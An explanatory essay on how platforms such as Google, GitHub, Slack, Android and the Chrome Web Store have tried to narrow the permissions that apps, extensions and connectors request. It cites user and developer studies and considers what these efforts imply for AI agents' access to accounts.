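In October 2018, Google published the results of an internal review of outside developers' access, *Project Strobe* (Smith, 2018), and announced that users would be able to grant or refuse each permission separately. The review had also uncovered a bug that may have exposed private profile details from up to 500,000 accounts on Google+, the company's social network, though Google found no sign that anyone had misused them. Google was also under outside pressure after the *Wall Street Journal* reported in July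 2018 that developers could read Gmail users' messages (The Register, *Google's stunning plan to avoid apps slurping Gmail inboxes*, 2019).

Google promised that existing applications would let users approve each permission separately from the beginning of 2019 (Dawes, 2018). But in September 2021, Balash and colleagues found that the Google integrations of Dropbox and Zoom still made users accept every permission or none. According to Google's *Consent unbundling in Ads APIs* (2025), projects created before 2019 kept the all-or-nothing screen by default until a rollout planned for May 2025, more than six years after the promised date. Some applications for Google Chat, Google's messaging service, had to wait until January 2026 (Google, 2026).

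Granular permissions may have been delayed partly because they created work for developers. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* warns against code that assumes the user has agreed to every request. An application has to check which permissions the user granted and switch off any feature that depends on a refused one. Older applications that didn't check might have failed in confusing ways.

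Vendors can also discourage people from granting only some permissions. ReportGarden's *Important Update April 2025* (2025) told customers of its reporting software to grant full permissions when they linked their Google accounts. The company may well have needed all the permissions, but a vendor that didn't need them could give the same advice.

Separate consent for each scope doesn't help when a single scope allows more than the task needs. A user can share a calendar and refuse access to Drive, but can't use `gmail.compose` to let an application write drafts without also letting it send email. Employees may not get to choose at all, because Google's change didn't apply to applications that a company had marked as trusted.

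### A price on reading email

Google went further with Gmail. It limited access to approved kinds of application, such as email programs and backup services, and told reviewers to insist on the narrowest scopes that would work. It also classed the most powerful scopes as restricted, and most applications that used them on consumer accounts had to pass an outside security assessment.

The assessment cost between $15,000 and $75,000 or more a year, according to The Register. This was a serious problem for small developers, because $15,000 is $15 per user for an application with 1,000 users, while $75,000 is less than eight cents per user for one with a million. GMass, which makes a Gmail extension, reported that two smaller services, Context.io and EmailMonkey, had already announced plans to close.

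The fee gives developers a reason to request less, but only if a narrower scope exists. An application that just sends email can use `gmail.send`, which isn't restricted, and avoid the assessment. One that reads only this week's messages has no narrower scope to request, so it needs the same assessment as one that reads the whole mailbox. James Ivings, whose small company made a tool for unsubscribing from mailing lists, told The Register that a more granular set of access rules would help.

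Google did create a narrower option for Drive. 9to5Google's *Google Drive limiting third-party access to user data* (2019) describes rules that would require applications to let users pick which files to share. This may be easier with files than with email, because a user can often point to the document an application needs, while someone who wants a summary of a week's email can't easily pick out every relevant message first.

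As part of its review, Google restricted which Android apps could access text messages and call logs. Google (2019) reported that the number of apps with this access then fell by more than 98%. This suggests that a platform can remove access much faster by limiting which apps may ask for it than by giving users another choice. The figure doesn't show how many of the apps that lost access had needed it, although Google said they could still deliver their core services.

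### GitHub's missing read-only scope

GitHub's `repo` scope gives an application full access to every public and private code repository the user can reach. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, it also covers webhooks (automatic messages to other services), team memberships and some of an organization's projects. A developer who requests it rarely has to worry about missing permissions, and GitHub has fewer scopes to maintain.

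Some developers want narrower permissions than the platform offers. Code Climate checks the quality of customers' code and has no reason to change it. But its *Setting GitHub OAuth Permission Levels* explains that the company must request write access because GitHub has no read-only equivalent of the `repo` scope. GitHub confirms that OAuth scopes can't make access to source code read-only.

In other cases the developer made a mistake. The developers of Review Board, a code review tool, had been telling users to create GitHub tokens with three scopes when the tool needed only `repo`. They discovered this while adding support for GitHub's newer tokens, according to Review Board's *Support GitHub fine-grained PATs*. Switching to a system with narrower permissions can reveal such mistakes, because developers have to work out which permissions their software uses.

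GitHub introduced those newer, fine-grained tokens in October 2022, presenting them as a way to reduce the damage from stolen credentials (GitHub, 2022). Users could limit a token to chosen repositories, pick from more than 50 permissions, and set each permission to read-only or to read and write. For example, a token could let its holder read issue reports but not the code.

At first the new tokens didn't work with one of GitHub's two main APIs, or with projects run by organizations the user didn't belong to. People who needed either had to keep using the old tokens. The new tokens also didn't change `repo`, so a vendor that still connects through an ordinary OAuth application has the same coarse permissions to choose from. GitHub recommends that vendors instead build a GitHub App, a kind of integration that uses the finer permissions.

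### Slack replaces one permission with many

Slack, a workplace messaging service, had a single `bot` scope for automated assistants. Among many other things, it let bots post in any public channel without joining it. Atlassian, which makes a Slack integration, told its customers that developers could not select only the access they needed.

Slack began replacing the scope in October 2019, partly for commercial reasons. *Introducing a dramatically upgraded Slack app toolkit* (Elliott, 2019) told developers that narrower permissions would make it easier for companies to approve their apps and so lead to wider adoption. When an IT department examines each request, instead of individual users clicking through a consent screen, a vendor may lose more customers by asking for too much access at first than by asking for more later.

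The change was hard work for some developers. Doubrovkine, who ran several Slack bots, had to replace the code that received messages. Each existing customer also had to reinstall the bot, so Doubrovkine ran the old and new versions side by side.

Slack's *Migrating classic apps* tells developers to find the scope that matches each operation their app uses. But the migration tool preselects all the permissions from the old `bot` scope, so developers have to untick the ones they don't want. Since hardly anyone changed GitHub's default toolsets, some developers probably left Slack's boxes ticked too. Slack reviews each scope for apps in its public marketplace, which should catch some of the unneeded permissions.

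Narrower permissions can also make an app seem to request more access. A bot that used to request one scope may now request a dozen, even if its total access has shrunk. Slack has to explain to developers that the longer list describes more accurately what the app can do. Customers who judge apps by the length of the list could prefer the one with broader access.

### Old access can last for years

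When an API's owner introduces narrower permissions, it also has to decide what to do about applications that already have broad access.

| Change | Announced | What happened to older access |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's new login rules | April 2014 | Existing applications had a year to adapt |
| Google's separate consent | October 2018 | Existing grants stayed valid |
| Google's Gmail review | October 2018 | Applications that didn't comply faced losing access in 2019 |
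| Slack's granular permissions | October 2019 | Older apps still work |
| GitHub's fine-grained tokens | October 2022 | Older tokens still work |

Slack's *Discontinuing support for legacy custom bots and classic apps* (2024) first set September 2025 as the end date for support, which the company postponed three times, eventually to November 2026. In December 2025 Slack dropped the deadline after feedback from customers and developers, according to its *Classic apps deprecation paused* (2025). An app with the old `bot` scope could therefore keep using it more than six years after Slack introduced the replacement.

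Slack had good reason to worry about breaking its customers' apps. In a typical week in September 2019, customers used more than 500,000 apps they had built for themselves, many of which probably had no one assigned to update them. Facebook and Google were more willing to end old access, perhaps because their changes mainly affected outside companies and a privacy scandal would have damaged their own reputations.

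Google's Gmail deadline was unusually strict. Wen said Google would revoke existing access after March 2019 if a developer hadn't submitted an application for review. Google later warned users that some applications would lose access from July 15, TechSpot reported. When Google introduced separate consent, however, it told developers that existing tokens would keep working without any action by the user, so someone who had accepted a broad bundle years earlier wouldn't see the new choice unless the application asked again.

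### What users remember agreeing to

Long-lived access would matter less if people checked it regularly. Balash and colleagues surveyed 432 Google users in spring 2021, and 214 of them completed a second survey. These 214 installed a browser extension that read the list of applications connected to their Google accounts, so the researchers could ask about real grants instead of relying on participants' memory alone.

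Of the 214 participants, 143 had at least one outside application with access to their account data. The researchers showed each of them up to three of these applications: the oldest, the newest and one chosen at random. A third couldn't remember authorizing at least one of the applications they were shown, and 49% hadn't known that at least one could access their account. About 80% of the group rarely or never reviewed their applications' access.

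Participants were no better at remembering their newest application than their oldest, perhaps because many people never paid much attention to the consent screen. Some also trusted an application because the request came through Google. One participant wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google."

The applications had held their access for an average of 285 days, and in one case for almost seven years. When shown a list of each permission, 61% of the 143 participants rated at least one as unnecessary. This suggests demand for narrower grants, but it doesn't measure over-privilege, because people can misjudge what an application needs. The sample was also younger than the general population, and participants may have overstated how much they remembered.

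The typical application had only two permissions, but a single Google permission can cover reading, sending and permanently deleting all of a person's email. A short consent screen can therefore hide broad access, and so can a short tool list.

Most participants wanted Google to require them to reapprove applications regularly, and 59% chose once a year. Facebook introduced something similar after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Yearly renewal would remove access that people had forgotten about, but it could also interrupt an application that someone relies on.

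### Applications with fixed features and agents without them

Coarse scopes excuse broad access requests only when the vendor doesn't control the API. When Code Climate requests write access, GitHub is responsible for the lack of a narrower option. But Google both offers a calendar connector and defines the Calendar scopes, and GitHub is in the same position with its MCP server. These companies can create narrower scopes if their connectors need them, though it would take some work and their other developers might have to adapt.

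Better menus would still leave a problem that is specific to agents. Ivings's unsubscribing tool does one job, so its developer can decide before release what it needs. For an application with n features, where N(f) is the set of actions that feature f requires, the full list is:

N = N(f₁) ∪ N(f₂) ∪ … ∪ N(fₙ)

When an app has a fixed list of features, its developer can work out once which permissions they need and request scopes that cover them. A general agent has no such list. One user may ask it to find an old receipt, and the next may ask it to reorganize an entire mailbox. If its developer tries to prepare for every possible request, the agent will need permission to do nearly everything the API allows, and even fine-grained scopes won't make the grant much smaller.

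A connector's vendor can't know what a user will ask for, but it knows which scope each of its tools needs. The connector could request read access at the start and ask for permission to send email only when the agent first tries to send one. Google already advises developers to request scopes only when a task requires them, and MCP has rules for doing the same.

This works best while the user is present. An agent that sorts email overnight may have to stop if it needs another permission, so its owner will be tempted to grant everything in advance. Google anticipated a similar difficulty in its 2018 rules for Gmail. For applications that read email without the user's regular involvement, it said it would show extra warnings and make users grant access again periodically.

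## What did mobile app permissions change, and what failed?

When Google launched its Android phone operating system in 2008, users had to decide on an app's permissions before installing it. Developers listed the permissions in a file inside the app, and Android showed the more serious ones to the user just before installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. Someone who wanted a navigation app but didn't want it to read their contacts had to do without the app.

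The list protected few people because most never read it. Google has since tried several other approaches, and those that developers couldn't ignore reduced access the most.

### Mistakes behind the extra permissions

Every app contained both its list of permissions and its code, so researchers could compare the two. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) did this for 940 apps with their tool, Stowaway.

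They had to start by finding out which operations needed which permissions, because Google's documentation covered only 78 operations. The researchers modified Android to record every permission check, ran automated tests and found 1,259 operations that needed a permission. Stowaway then searched each app's code for them. If R is the set of permissions an app requests and P(c) is the set that operation c needs, the excess for an app that uses operations c₁ to cₙ is:

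excess = R − (P(c₁) ∪ P(c₂) ∪ … ∪ P(cₙ))

About a third of the apps had permissions they didn't need, but usually only a few. Of those apps, 56% had only one unneeded permission and 94% had four or fewer. The tool seems to have been fairly accurate. In 40 apps that the researchers checked by hand, 39 of the 42 permissions it flagged were unnecessary.

Many of the extra permissions came from developers' misunderstandings. An app doesn't need the camera permission to take a picture through the phone's own camera app. Of the apps that requested that permission unnecessarily, 81% were taking pictures this way. Other developers confused permissions with similar names or copied bad advice from message boards. Some left in a permission they had used only for testing.

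These findings suggest that incentives don't explain all over-privilege. A developer who wanted people's data would probably request more than one extra permission and use them. About 9% of the over-privileged apps requested permissions that Android never grants to ordinary apps, so their developers gained nothing by asking. Felt and colleagues conclude that developers were trying to follow least privilege but often failed because the documentation was poor.

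But Stowaway counts a permission as needed if any code in the app uses it, including code for advertising. It would not flag an app that collected its users' locations only to sell them. Kummer and Schulte could detect that kind of excess by comparing free and paid apps, and they found it in many free versions. So error may explain many of the permissions that apps never use, while incentives explain some of those they do use.

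Android's update rules also gave developers a reason to request permissions before they needed them. Android wouldn't automatically install an update that requested a new permission, so a developer who expected to need one later could keep updates automatic by requesting it from the start.

### Longer lists that few people read

Android apps tended to request more permissions as they aged. *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, by Wei, Gomez and colleagues, tracked 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions between 2009 and 2012. Developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times. Updates to Android itself accounted for less than 3% of these changes.

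New features could explain many of the additions, so the researchers also ran Stowaway on every version. Their figures imply that about 37% of the apps were over-privileged at the beginning, and 44.8% were by the end. Part of the rise may be a measurement error. Felt and colleagues built Stowaway for Android 2.2, so unless someone updated it, it could have wrongly flagged newer permissions as unnecessary. The permission for short-range wireless communication, one of those most often behind the rise, didn't exist in Android 2.2.

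Over the same period, the number of permissions Android offered grew from 103 to 165. Most of the new ones were for phone manufacturers. Wei and colleagues found only one possible case in which Google had split a broad permission into narrower ones, so developers who wanted to request less access had hardly any new ways to do so.

Users were supposed to notice when an app requested too many permissions. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online in late 2011 and interviewed another 25, watching them install apps. In each group, 17% looked at the permissions during an installation. In the interview group, 42% didn't know the permissions list existed.

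People could read the list without understanding it. The online survey asked each person what three permissions allowed, and only eight of 302 people (3%) got all three right. The test was strict because people had to choose every right answer and no wrong ones, but some mistakes were serious. Android listed the permission to place calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". Almost as many people thought this permission let an app charge their credit card (32%) as knew it let an app place calls (35%). Even the researchers discovered only later that any app could view and edit the user's photos without a permission.

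About 90% of apps displayed a permission warning, and a few participants said they had stopped looking at the warnings. One in five interviewees described canceling an installation because of the permissions, so the warnings did help a minority, though canceling was the only way to object.

### Asking at the moment of use

With Android 6.0, released in late 2015, Google required apps to request sensitive permissions while running, usually when they first needed them, rather than at installation. Users could now refuse a permission and keep using the rest of the app. For example, someone who denied a messaging app access to the camera could still send text.

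However, Android asks users to approve permissions in groups. The SMS group in Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* includes permissions to read, receive and send text messages. If an app has declared all three, a user who lets it read one login code may also let it read every other message and send new ones. Grouping reduces the number of prompts, but users must still accept some permissions together, as they once did for all of an app's permissions at installation.

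Developers could also put off the change, because for about three years an app built for an older version of Android could keep requesting all its permissions at installation, even on a new phone. Mayya and Viswanathan (2019), in *Delaying Informed Consent*, note that when Apple introduced similar controls on the iPhone in 2012, every app had to comply to run on the latest version of iOS. They attribute Google's slower approach to the variety of devices that run Android.

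The delay let researchers see which developers wanted to keep the old system. Mayya and Viswanathan tracked 13,599 popular apps each month from April 2016 to March 2018. They called a permission essential if more than 75% of apps with a similar purpose requested it. For example, nearly all navigation apps need the phone's location, but few need its call log.

Apps with more non-essential permissions, relative to their harmless ones, switched later, while essential permissions made no difference. Developers have to write code to handle a refusal of either kind, so extra work can't easily explain the pattern. The apps that delayed hadn't delayed an earlier upgrade that left the installation list in place. The 75% rule is crude, since an app with an unusual feature may need an unusual permission. Still, these findings are good evidence that some developers wanted to avoid giving users a choice.

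Apps that switched to the new system, which let users refuse more requests, asked for only about 6% fewer non-essential permissions than similar apps that hadn't switched, or roughly one fewer permission for every six apps.

### Limiting who may ask for text messages

In October 2018 Google stopped leaving decisions about the most sensitive permissions to users. It announced that an app on Google Play, Android's main app store, could read text messages or call logs only if the user had chosen it as the phone's default app for texts or calls (Bankhead, 2018). Developers of existing apps had 90 days to remove the permissions or submit a form explaining why they needed them.

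Google allows exceptions if the permission serves an app's core function, without which the app would be useless, and if no alternative exists. According to *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes* (Bankhead, 2019), reviewers consider whether an ordinary user would understand the request, how much the feature helps, how important the permission is to the app, and what could go wrong if every app with the same purpose had this access. A developer thinking about a single app has little reason to consider that last risk.

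The table gives examples from the rules that Google publishes for developers.

| What the app does | May it request access? | Narrower alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms a phone number by texting a code | No | A function that handles the code without a permission, or the user types it in |
| Invites a friend by text | No | The app opens the phone's messaging app with the text filled in |
| Backs up the user's messages | Yes, if Google approves | None |
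| Runs automated tasks the user has set up | Yes, if Google approves | None |
| Tracks a family member's phone | No | None listed |
| Collects messages for market research | No | None listed |

The first two uses show why the policy could remove so much access. Many apps had requested permission to read every message just to receive one code. Google had already built a way to receive the code without that permission, so developers didn't have to give up the feature.

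In April 2019, Google reported that the number of apps with this access had fallen by more than 98%, and that the vast majority of the apps that lost it had switched to an alternative or dropped a minor function (Samat, 2019, *Improving the update process with your feedback*). Google also removed apps whose developers never submitted a form, so some of the fall may have come from abandoned apps leaving the store.

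Users also lost some features they valued because of the policy, as Samat acknowledges. Slashdot's *Google's New SMS and Call Permission Policy is Crippling Apps* reports that Tasker, an automation app, won an exemption. Cerberus, which helps people find lost phones, didn't, and its developers removed the functions that depended on these permissions. Other developers complained that the form was confusing, that reviews took too long and that no human seemed to be making the decisions. Google said that people reviewed every sensitive case, and promised clearer explanations and more staff. A rule based on an app's purpose therefore needs many reviewers, and their mistakes can remove useful features as well as excess access.

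Google also had to stop developers from getting the same data another way. Its policy forbids apps from inferring a user's messages or calls from other permissions or outside sources. It also limits Android's accessibility service, which can read the screen and press buttons for people who have trouble using a phone. An app with that access could open the messaging app and read everything there, much as a generic executor can reach operations that have no dedicated tool. The current policy bars developers from requesting the service for an app that "autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions", which seems to exclude most AI agents.

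### Telling developers what similar apps do without

Google tried a gentler method for other permissions. In August 2017 it began notifying developers when their app requested a permission that almost no similar app used. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019), written by Google employees, describes how the notifications worked and how developers responded.

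The store's categories were too broad for the comparison. For instance, "Travel and Local" includes both navigation and hotel booking apps. The researchers instead trained a model on apps' descriptions and on which apps people tended to click on together, and used it to find 150 to 200 close matches for each app.

Suppose a calculator app requests access to the user's contacts, and Google finds 200 similar calculators. At first, Google notified the developer only if fewer than 1% of the similar apps used the permission, which means at most one of the 200. In September 2018 it raised the limit to 3%, or at most five. The notice appeared in a report that developers could read before publishing a new version. Developers could ignore it, but Google warned them that unnecessary permissions "can affect your app's visibility on Google Play".

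By February 2019 Google had sent notices about 19,215 apps, and developers removed at least one permission from 59% of them. The researchers looked at two other groups of apps to estimate how many would have lost a permission without a notice.

| Apps | Removed at least one permission | Average number removed per app |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual permissions, developer notified | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual permissions, developer not notified | 45% | 1.7 |
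| No unusual permissions | 9% | 0.3 |

The apps with unusual permissions and no notice are the better comparison, and they suggest that the notice probably added about 14 percentage points, or roughly 2,600 apps. This estimate is uncertain because Google didn't choose at random which developers received a notice, and those who didn't receive one may have differed in other ways.

The 59% figure also overstates how far developers complied with the notice. They removed only 20% of the permissions that Google had specifically questioned. The rate was 65% for a permission to list the accounts on a phone but 7% for the camera, perhaps because more of the apps had a real use for a camera. Almost nine in ten of the permissions they removed were ones the notice hadn't mentioned. Peddinti and colleagues suggest that the notice led developers to review their whole list of permissions, which is plausible,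 though some of these removals would have happened anyway.

Sending a notice takes much less work than having a person review the app, and a developer with an unusual but legitimate feature can keep the permission. But this method, like Longo and colleagues' comparison of Microsoft 365 apps, finds only apps that stand out from their group.

It is also hard to tell why the notice worked. Developers who had made a mistake learned about it, but everyone who received a notice also learned that the permission might drive users away. The researchers didn't test a version without the commercial warning, so developers may have been correcting mistakes, responding to the risk of losing users, or both.

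### Choosing a photo instead of granting access to all of them

Many apps need only a photo or two. To let a user set a profile picture, an app could request permission to read every image on the phone and then display them for the user to choose from. With the photo picker, which Google introduced in Android 13, Android displays the images itself and gives the app only those the user selects, so the app doesn't need the broad permission.

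Granting an app access to a picture when the user chooses it avoids several weaknesses of permission prompts. The user doesn't have to understand a technical description or predict what the app will do with a whole photo library, and the developer doesn't have to guess which permission the feature needs.

Even so, Android Authority reports that the vast majority of apps didn't adopt the new picker and kept using Android's older file picker or one of their own, which required broad access. Google made the new picker work on much older phones and let people choose pictures from their online Google Photos library, but many developers still didn't adopt it. They had little reason to rewrite an app that already worked, and some may have preferred a picker that matched their own design.

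Google then made the change mandatory. Under a policy it announced in October 2023, an app built for Android 13 or later may request access to all photos or videos only if a picker isn't enough for its core function. A gallery app that organizes the user's whole collection can qualify, but an app that needs a profile picture can't. Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives* explains that having a custom picker isn't enough reason either. The developer must show why Android's picker, or another alternative, wouldn't work.

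Apps had to comply fully by May 28, 2025, or face removal from the store, and the policy was still in place in 2026. Apps that companies distribute privately to their own staff are exempt. Google hasn't published a figure like the 98% for text messages, so it isn't clear how many apps gave up broad access to photos.

In April 2026 Google extended the approach to contacts, announcing a picker that shares only the people a user selects (Google, 2026). It also announced a button that gives an app the user's location once. Under the new policy, an app built for Android 17 or later may request the whole address book only if the app can't work without it. Google's help page sets October 28, 2026 as the deadline, but *Google Play Contacts Policy 2027 for Capacitor*, a guide for app developers (robingenz, 2026), gives January 27, 2027.

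Developers can apply for access to the full address book for certain uses, including AI assistants. If someone tells an assistant to "email Priya", it has to find Priya's address, and making the user pick Priya from a list would defeat much of the purpose. The developer still has to explain to Google why the contact picker isn't enough. If Google agrees, the assistant can read every contact, even when a task requires only one.

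## What did browser extension stores learn about asking for less?

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as blocking ads or checking spelling. Extensions are more like connectors than most phone apps are, because they can act inside accounts the user has already signed in to. If someone has their email open, an extension with access to that page can read the messages without the password.

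Extensions also update automatically and can change owners. Incogni's *One More Chrome Extension?* points out that users grant permissions to the extension, not to its developer, so a company that buys the extension gets its access too. Attackers can also take over extensions. In 2017, they compromised eight, with more than 4.8 million users in total, and stole login details, according to *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025).

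Google has been trying to limit this access since it opened Chrome to extensions in 2009, but one of its main protections also gave developers a reason to request more access at the start.

### From full access to a list of permissions

Early Firefox extensions ran with all of the user's powers. Even a weather extension could read or change the user's files and start other programs. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that only three needed this much power. But 19 of the 25 used browser functions that were more powerful than necessary, which made it difficult to reduce their access.

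Chrome adopted the system that Barth and colleagues designed in response. Every extension includes a manifest file, where the developer lists the permissions the extension needs. Some permissions allow it to use a browser function, such as reading bookmarks or cookies (small pieces of data that can keep a user signed in to a website). Others, called host permissions, name the websites the extension may read and change. A host permission can cover one site or, with the pattern `<all_urls>`, all of them. Chrome warns the user about the more serious permissions at installation, and the user accepts them all or cancels.

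An extension's permission list also limits what an attacker can do. Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, reviewed 100 Chrome extensions and found 27 with flaws that could give an attacker full control of the extension. The attacker would have only the permissions the developer had requested, and this limit made about half of the flaws much less serious. Requesting a permission the extension never uses removes some of that protection.

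Chrome gives developers two ways to request less at installation. They can mark a permission as optional, so the extension asks for it when the user turns on a feature that needs it. They can also use `activeTab`, which gives the extension access to a page only when the user invokes the extension there, for example by clicking its button.

Suppose an extension saves recipes from cooking websites. With the `<all_urls>` permission, it could read every page the user opens, including their bank's. With the `activeTab` permission, it can't read anything until the user clicks its button on a recipe. Chrome then gives it access to that tab until the user closes it or goes to another site. As with Android's photo picker, the user grants access by doing the task.

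`activeTab` also has a commercial advantage, because Chrome shows no warning for it. Google's *Protect user privacy* tells developers that people are more likely to install an extension with few warnings. But `activeTab` doesn't suit an ad blocker, which has to work on every page without a click.

### When an update asks for more

Because extensions update automatically, a developer could request very little at first and add powerful permissions later. Chrome therefore disables an extension if an update needs a permission that triggers a new warning, until the user accepts it. Users rarely have an equivalent safeguard when a connector gains more power over time.

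The details affect developers' incentives. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, a guide from the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that the browser compares the warnings for an extension's new version with the warnings for all the permissions the user has already granted. The table shows the results for several kinds of update.

| What the update does | Does Chrome disable the extension? |
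|---|---|
| Adds access to a second website | Yes, until the user accepts |
| Adds a website when the extension already has access to all of them | No |
| Adds a permission that has no warning | No |
| Restores a permission that an earlier version had | No, for users who granted it before |
| Adds an optional permission | No, but the extension must ask before using it |
| Starts using a permission it already had | No |

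A developer whose shopping extension works on one website will interrupt every user by adding another, while one who asked for access to all websites in the first version can add hundreds without interrupting anyone. Someone who buys or hijacks the second extension can do the same. The rule therefore best protects users of extensions that asked for little, but it gives developers a reason to ask for a lot. Android's old update rule had the same flaw.

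Developers have described losing users to the interruption. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes needing to let a website open two pop-up windows at once. The Chrome permission that allowed this also covered websites' use of cookies, location, microphones and cameras. After an update required the permission, 50,000 users left in a few days, compared with about 700 on an average day. Maddock then made the permission optional.

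Maddock thinks most of the people who left had long since stopped using the extension and noticed it only because of the prompt. If so, the update lost far fewer active users than the total number who left. Maddock also doesn't say how many users the extension had, so we can't calculate what share of them the later request drove away.

Even a small mistake can trigger the rule. In *Questions about disabled users and Chrome Store stats*, GrungeL (2023) reports accidentally changing part of a web address in the manifest and seeing a spike in uninstalls, even though they restored the old version immediately. In another discussion, *Extensions disabled after update*, a developer wrote that the rule had affected many others over the years and asked the store to warn developers before they publish. A Google employee told Idrees (2025), in *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*,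 that the logic behind the rule "is complicated". Developers who can't easily predict which changes will disable an extension have another reason to request broad access from the start.

The rule also catches mistakes. Chrome warned users of a test version of 1Password, a password manager, about a new permission. In *1Password Beta Chrome Extension requires new permissions?*, a 1Password developer explained that the team had forgotten to remove the permission, which was for a feature that wasn't active yet. Without the rule, users might never have known about the permission.

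None of these developers describes asking for too much in a first version to avoid a later prompt, though the rule gives them a clear incentive to do so. Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, suggest that the rule might be one reason for excess permissions, but they didn't test this, and the incentive's effect is still unknown.

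Much of the developer's risk comes from Chrome disabling the whole extension, including features that worked before the update. An optional permission avoids this because the user can refuse it and keep everything else. But optional permissions take more work to build and add a step for users.

### The rule against asking too much

Google had long encouraged extension developers to request as little access as possible. In May 2019 it announced that it would require this. If more than one permission could support a feature, developers would have to choose the one with access to the least data (Smith, 2019, *Update on Project Strobe*). Google said it would remove extensions that didn't comply, starting on October 15 (The Next Web, 2019).

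Google's current *Program Policies* also forbid developers to "future proof" an extension by requesting permissions for features they haven't built, a practice the update rule rewards. Developers could still justify more permissions by adding features, but a separate rule requires each extension to have a single, narrow purpose. For example, Google says an email notifier and a news aggregator should be two extensions that users can install and remove separately.

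Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues collected 136,018 extensions in December 2019, about two months after the deadline. As in the Android studies, an extension counted as over-privileged if it listed at least one permission whose functions didn't appear in its code. By this test, 80,470 of them (59.2%) were over-privileged.

The most common excess permission was `tabs`, which 56,463 extensions requested but apparently didn't use. An extension needs it only to see details such as a tab's address and title. More than 80 other functions and events for working with tabs require no permission, and Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues think the permission's name confuses developers. Requesting it also makes Chrome warn users that the extension can "Read your browsing activity", according to Google's *permission warnings*. Developers who never use the permission gain little from requesting it, and the warning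 may alarm their users, so much of this excess seems better explained by error than by incentives.

The 59.2% figure could be too high or too low. The researchers flagged 25,053 extensions for not using `activeTab`, but many were probably false alarms. `activeTab` temporarily unlocks functions that belong to other permissions, so a search of the code can easily miss its use. On the other hand, the researchers automatically passed any extension that listed only websites, so an extension that could read every website but needed only one would have counted as compliant.

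Excess access to cookies is more worrying, because someone who steals a login cookie may be able to get into the user's account. Of the 18,991 extensions that requested the `cookies` permission, 12,174 (64%) didn't appear to use it. Those 12,174 made up about 9% of all extensions in the study.

The researchers repeated the count six months later, which gives a rough test of whether the new rule was working.

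| Permission | Extensions that didn't appear to use it, December 2019 | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| `tabs` | 56,463 | 56,364 |
| `activeTab` | 25,053 | 27,173 |
| `cookies` | 12,174 | 11,352 |
| `webRequest` (observing the browser's traffic) | 10,667 | 10,128 |
| `management` (controlling other extensions) | 3,139 | 2,784 |

The number of extensions requesting the more dangerous permissions fell slightly, but possibly only because the store had fewer extensions. The rule seems to have had little practical effect on most developers in its first months.

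By the same figures, at least 18% of extensions requested `activeTab` in December 2019. The true share was probably higher, since the count leaves out extensions that visibly used it. But some extensions that requested `activeTab` may also have requested broad access, so the figures don't show how many replaced broad access with `activeTab`. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues counted required and optional permissions together, so their results don't show how many developers adopted optional ones.

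Google could change a developer's behavior by threatening to remove its extension. In May 2020 it nearly removed the extension for Pushbullet, a service that sends files and notifications between devices. To stay in the store, Pushbullet gave up the `tabs` permission and access to all websites. Pushbullet's *updating our chrome extension after our google scare* (2020) explains that the extension then worked less well. For example, it could no longer send images from some websites or avoid opening a site that was already open in another tab.

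Pushbullet then submitted a version that made the same permissions optional, without knowing whether Google would allow it. This design seems better than either earlier version because people who want the extra features can turn them on and everyone else can avoid the risk. Pushbullet adopted it only after Google intervened, even though optional permissions already existed.

Limits on permissions can be hard to enforce correctly. A developer who writes as lgug2z received an automated email about an extension that requested the `cookies` permission "without using it". The developer objected that the extension used a login cookie to send requests to its own website. It isn't clear who was right, since a browser can often attach such a cookie without this permission.

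More recent evidence suggests the problem has continued. Silva, Silva and colleagues (2025) audited 287 Chrome extensions and found that many had excessive permissions or access to sensitive data without a clear justification. According to CyberInsider, Google tightened a related rule in August 2026 so that developers may collect only the data strictly necessary for an extension's stated purpose. Later that month, Bay (2026) reported in *Chrome Web Store updates* that a surge in submissions had lengthened the store's reviews. Stricter rules may achieve little if reviewers have less time for each extension.

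### Letting users limit an extension to certain sites

Google has also given users some control that doesn't depend on the developer. According to ITPro's *Google to lock down Chrome extensions*, users can let an extension run on all sites, on specific sites or only when they click it. Chrome then gives the extension access only to sites that are in both sets:

sites it can reach = sites the developer requested ∩ sites the user allows

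If the recipe extension asks for access to every website, a user can set it to run only when clicked, which has much the same effect as `activeTab`. The developer doesn't have to publish a new version, and the limit still applies if someone else buys the extension.

But users have to find the setting and change it for each extension. There are no figures on how many do, though the share is probably small, as it was for GitHub's toolset settings. The setting also covers only websites, so it can't, for instance, separate Maddock's pop-up permission from access to the camera.

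### Manifest V3

In late 2018 Google proposed Manifest V3, a new version of the extension system that restricts what extensions can do even with the user's permission. The most disputed change affects ad blockers. Under the old system, a blocker could inspect each request before the browser sent it and decide whether to stop it, which also let the blocker read the user's traffic. Under V3, the blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, such as blocking all requests to a certain advertising company, and Chrome applies them, so the blocker can do much of its job without seeing the requests.

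Rules written in advance can't respond to everything that happens on a page, and Chrome limits their number. *Developers' Insight on Manifest v3 Privacy and Security Webextensions*, by Polčák, Maone and colleagues, surveyed developers about the change. Most respondents didn't think V3 made safe and private extensions easier to write, though one said their extension now handled fewer web requests and ran faster. The researchers wrote to 2,690 addresses and got only 33 usable replies, mostly from makers of privacy and security tools, so other developers may have had fewer problems.

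Developers were slow to switch until they had to. Google planned to drop the old version in January 2023 but paused the plan. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024) found that fewer than 5% of extensions had moved before the pause. By 2024, nine out of ten new extensions used V3. 9to5Google reported that Google later set August 31, 2026 as the date for removing all extensions still using the old version from its store.

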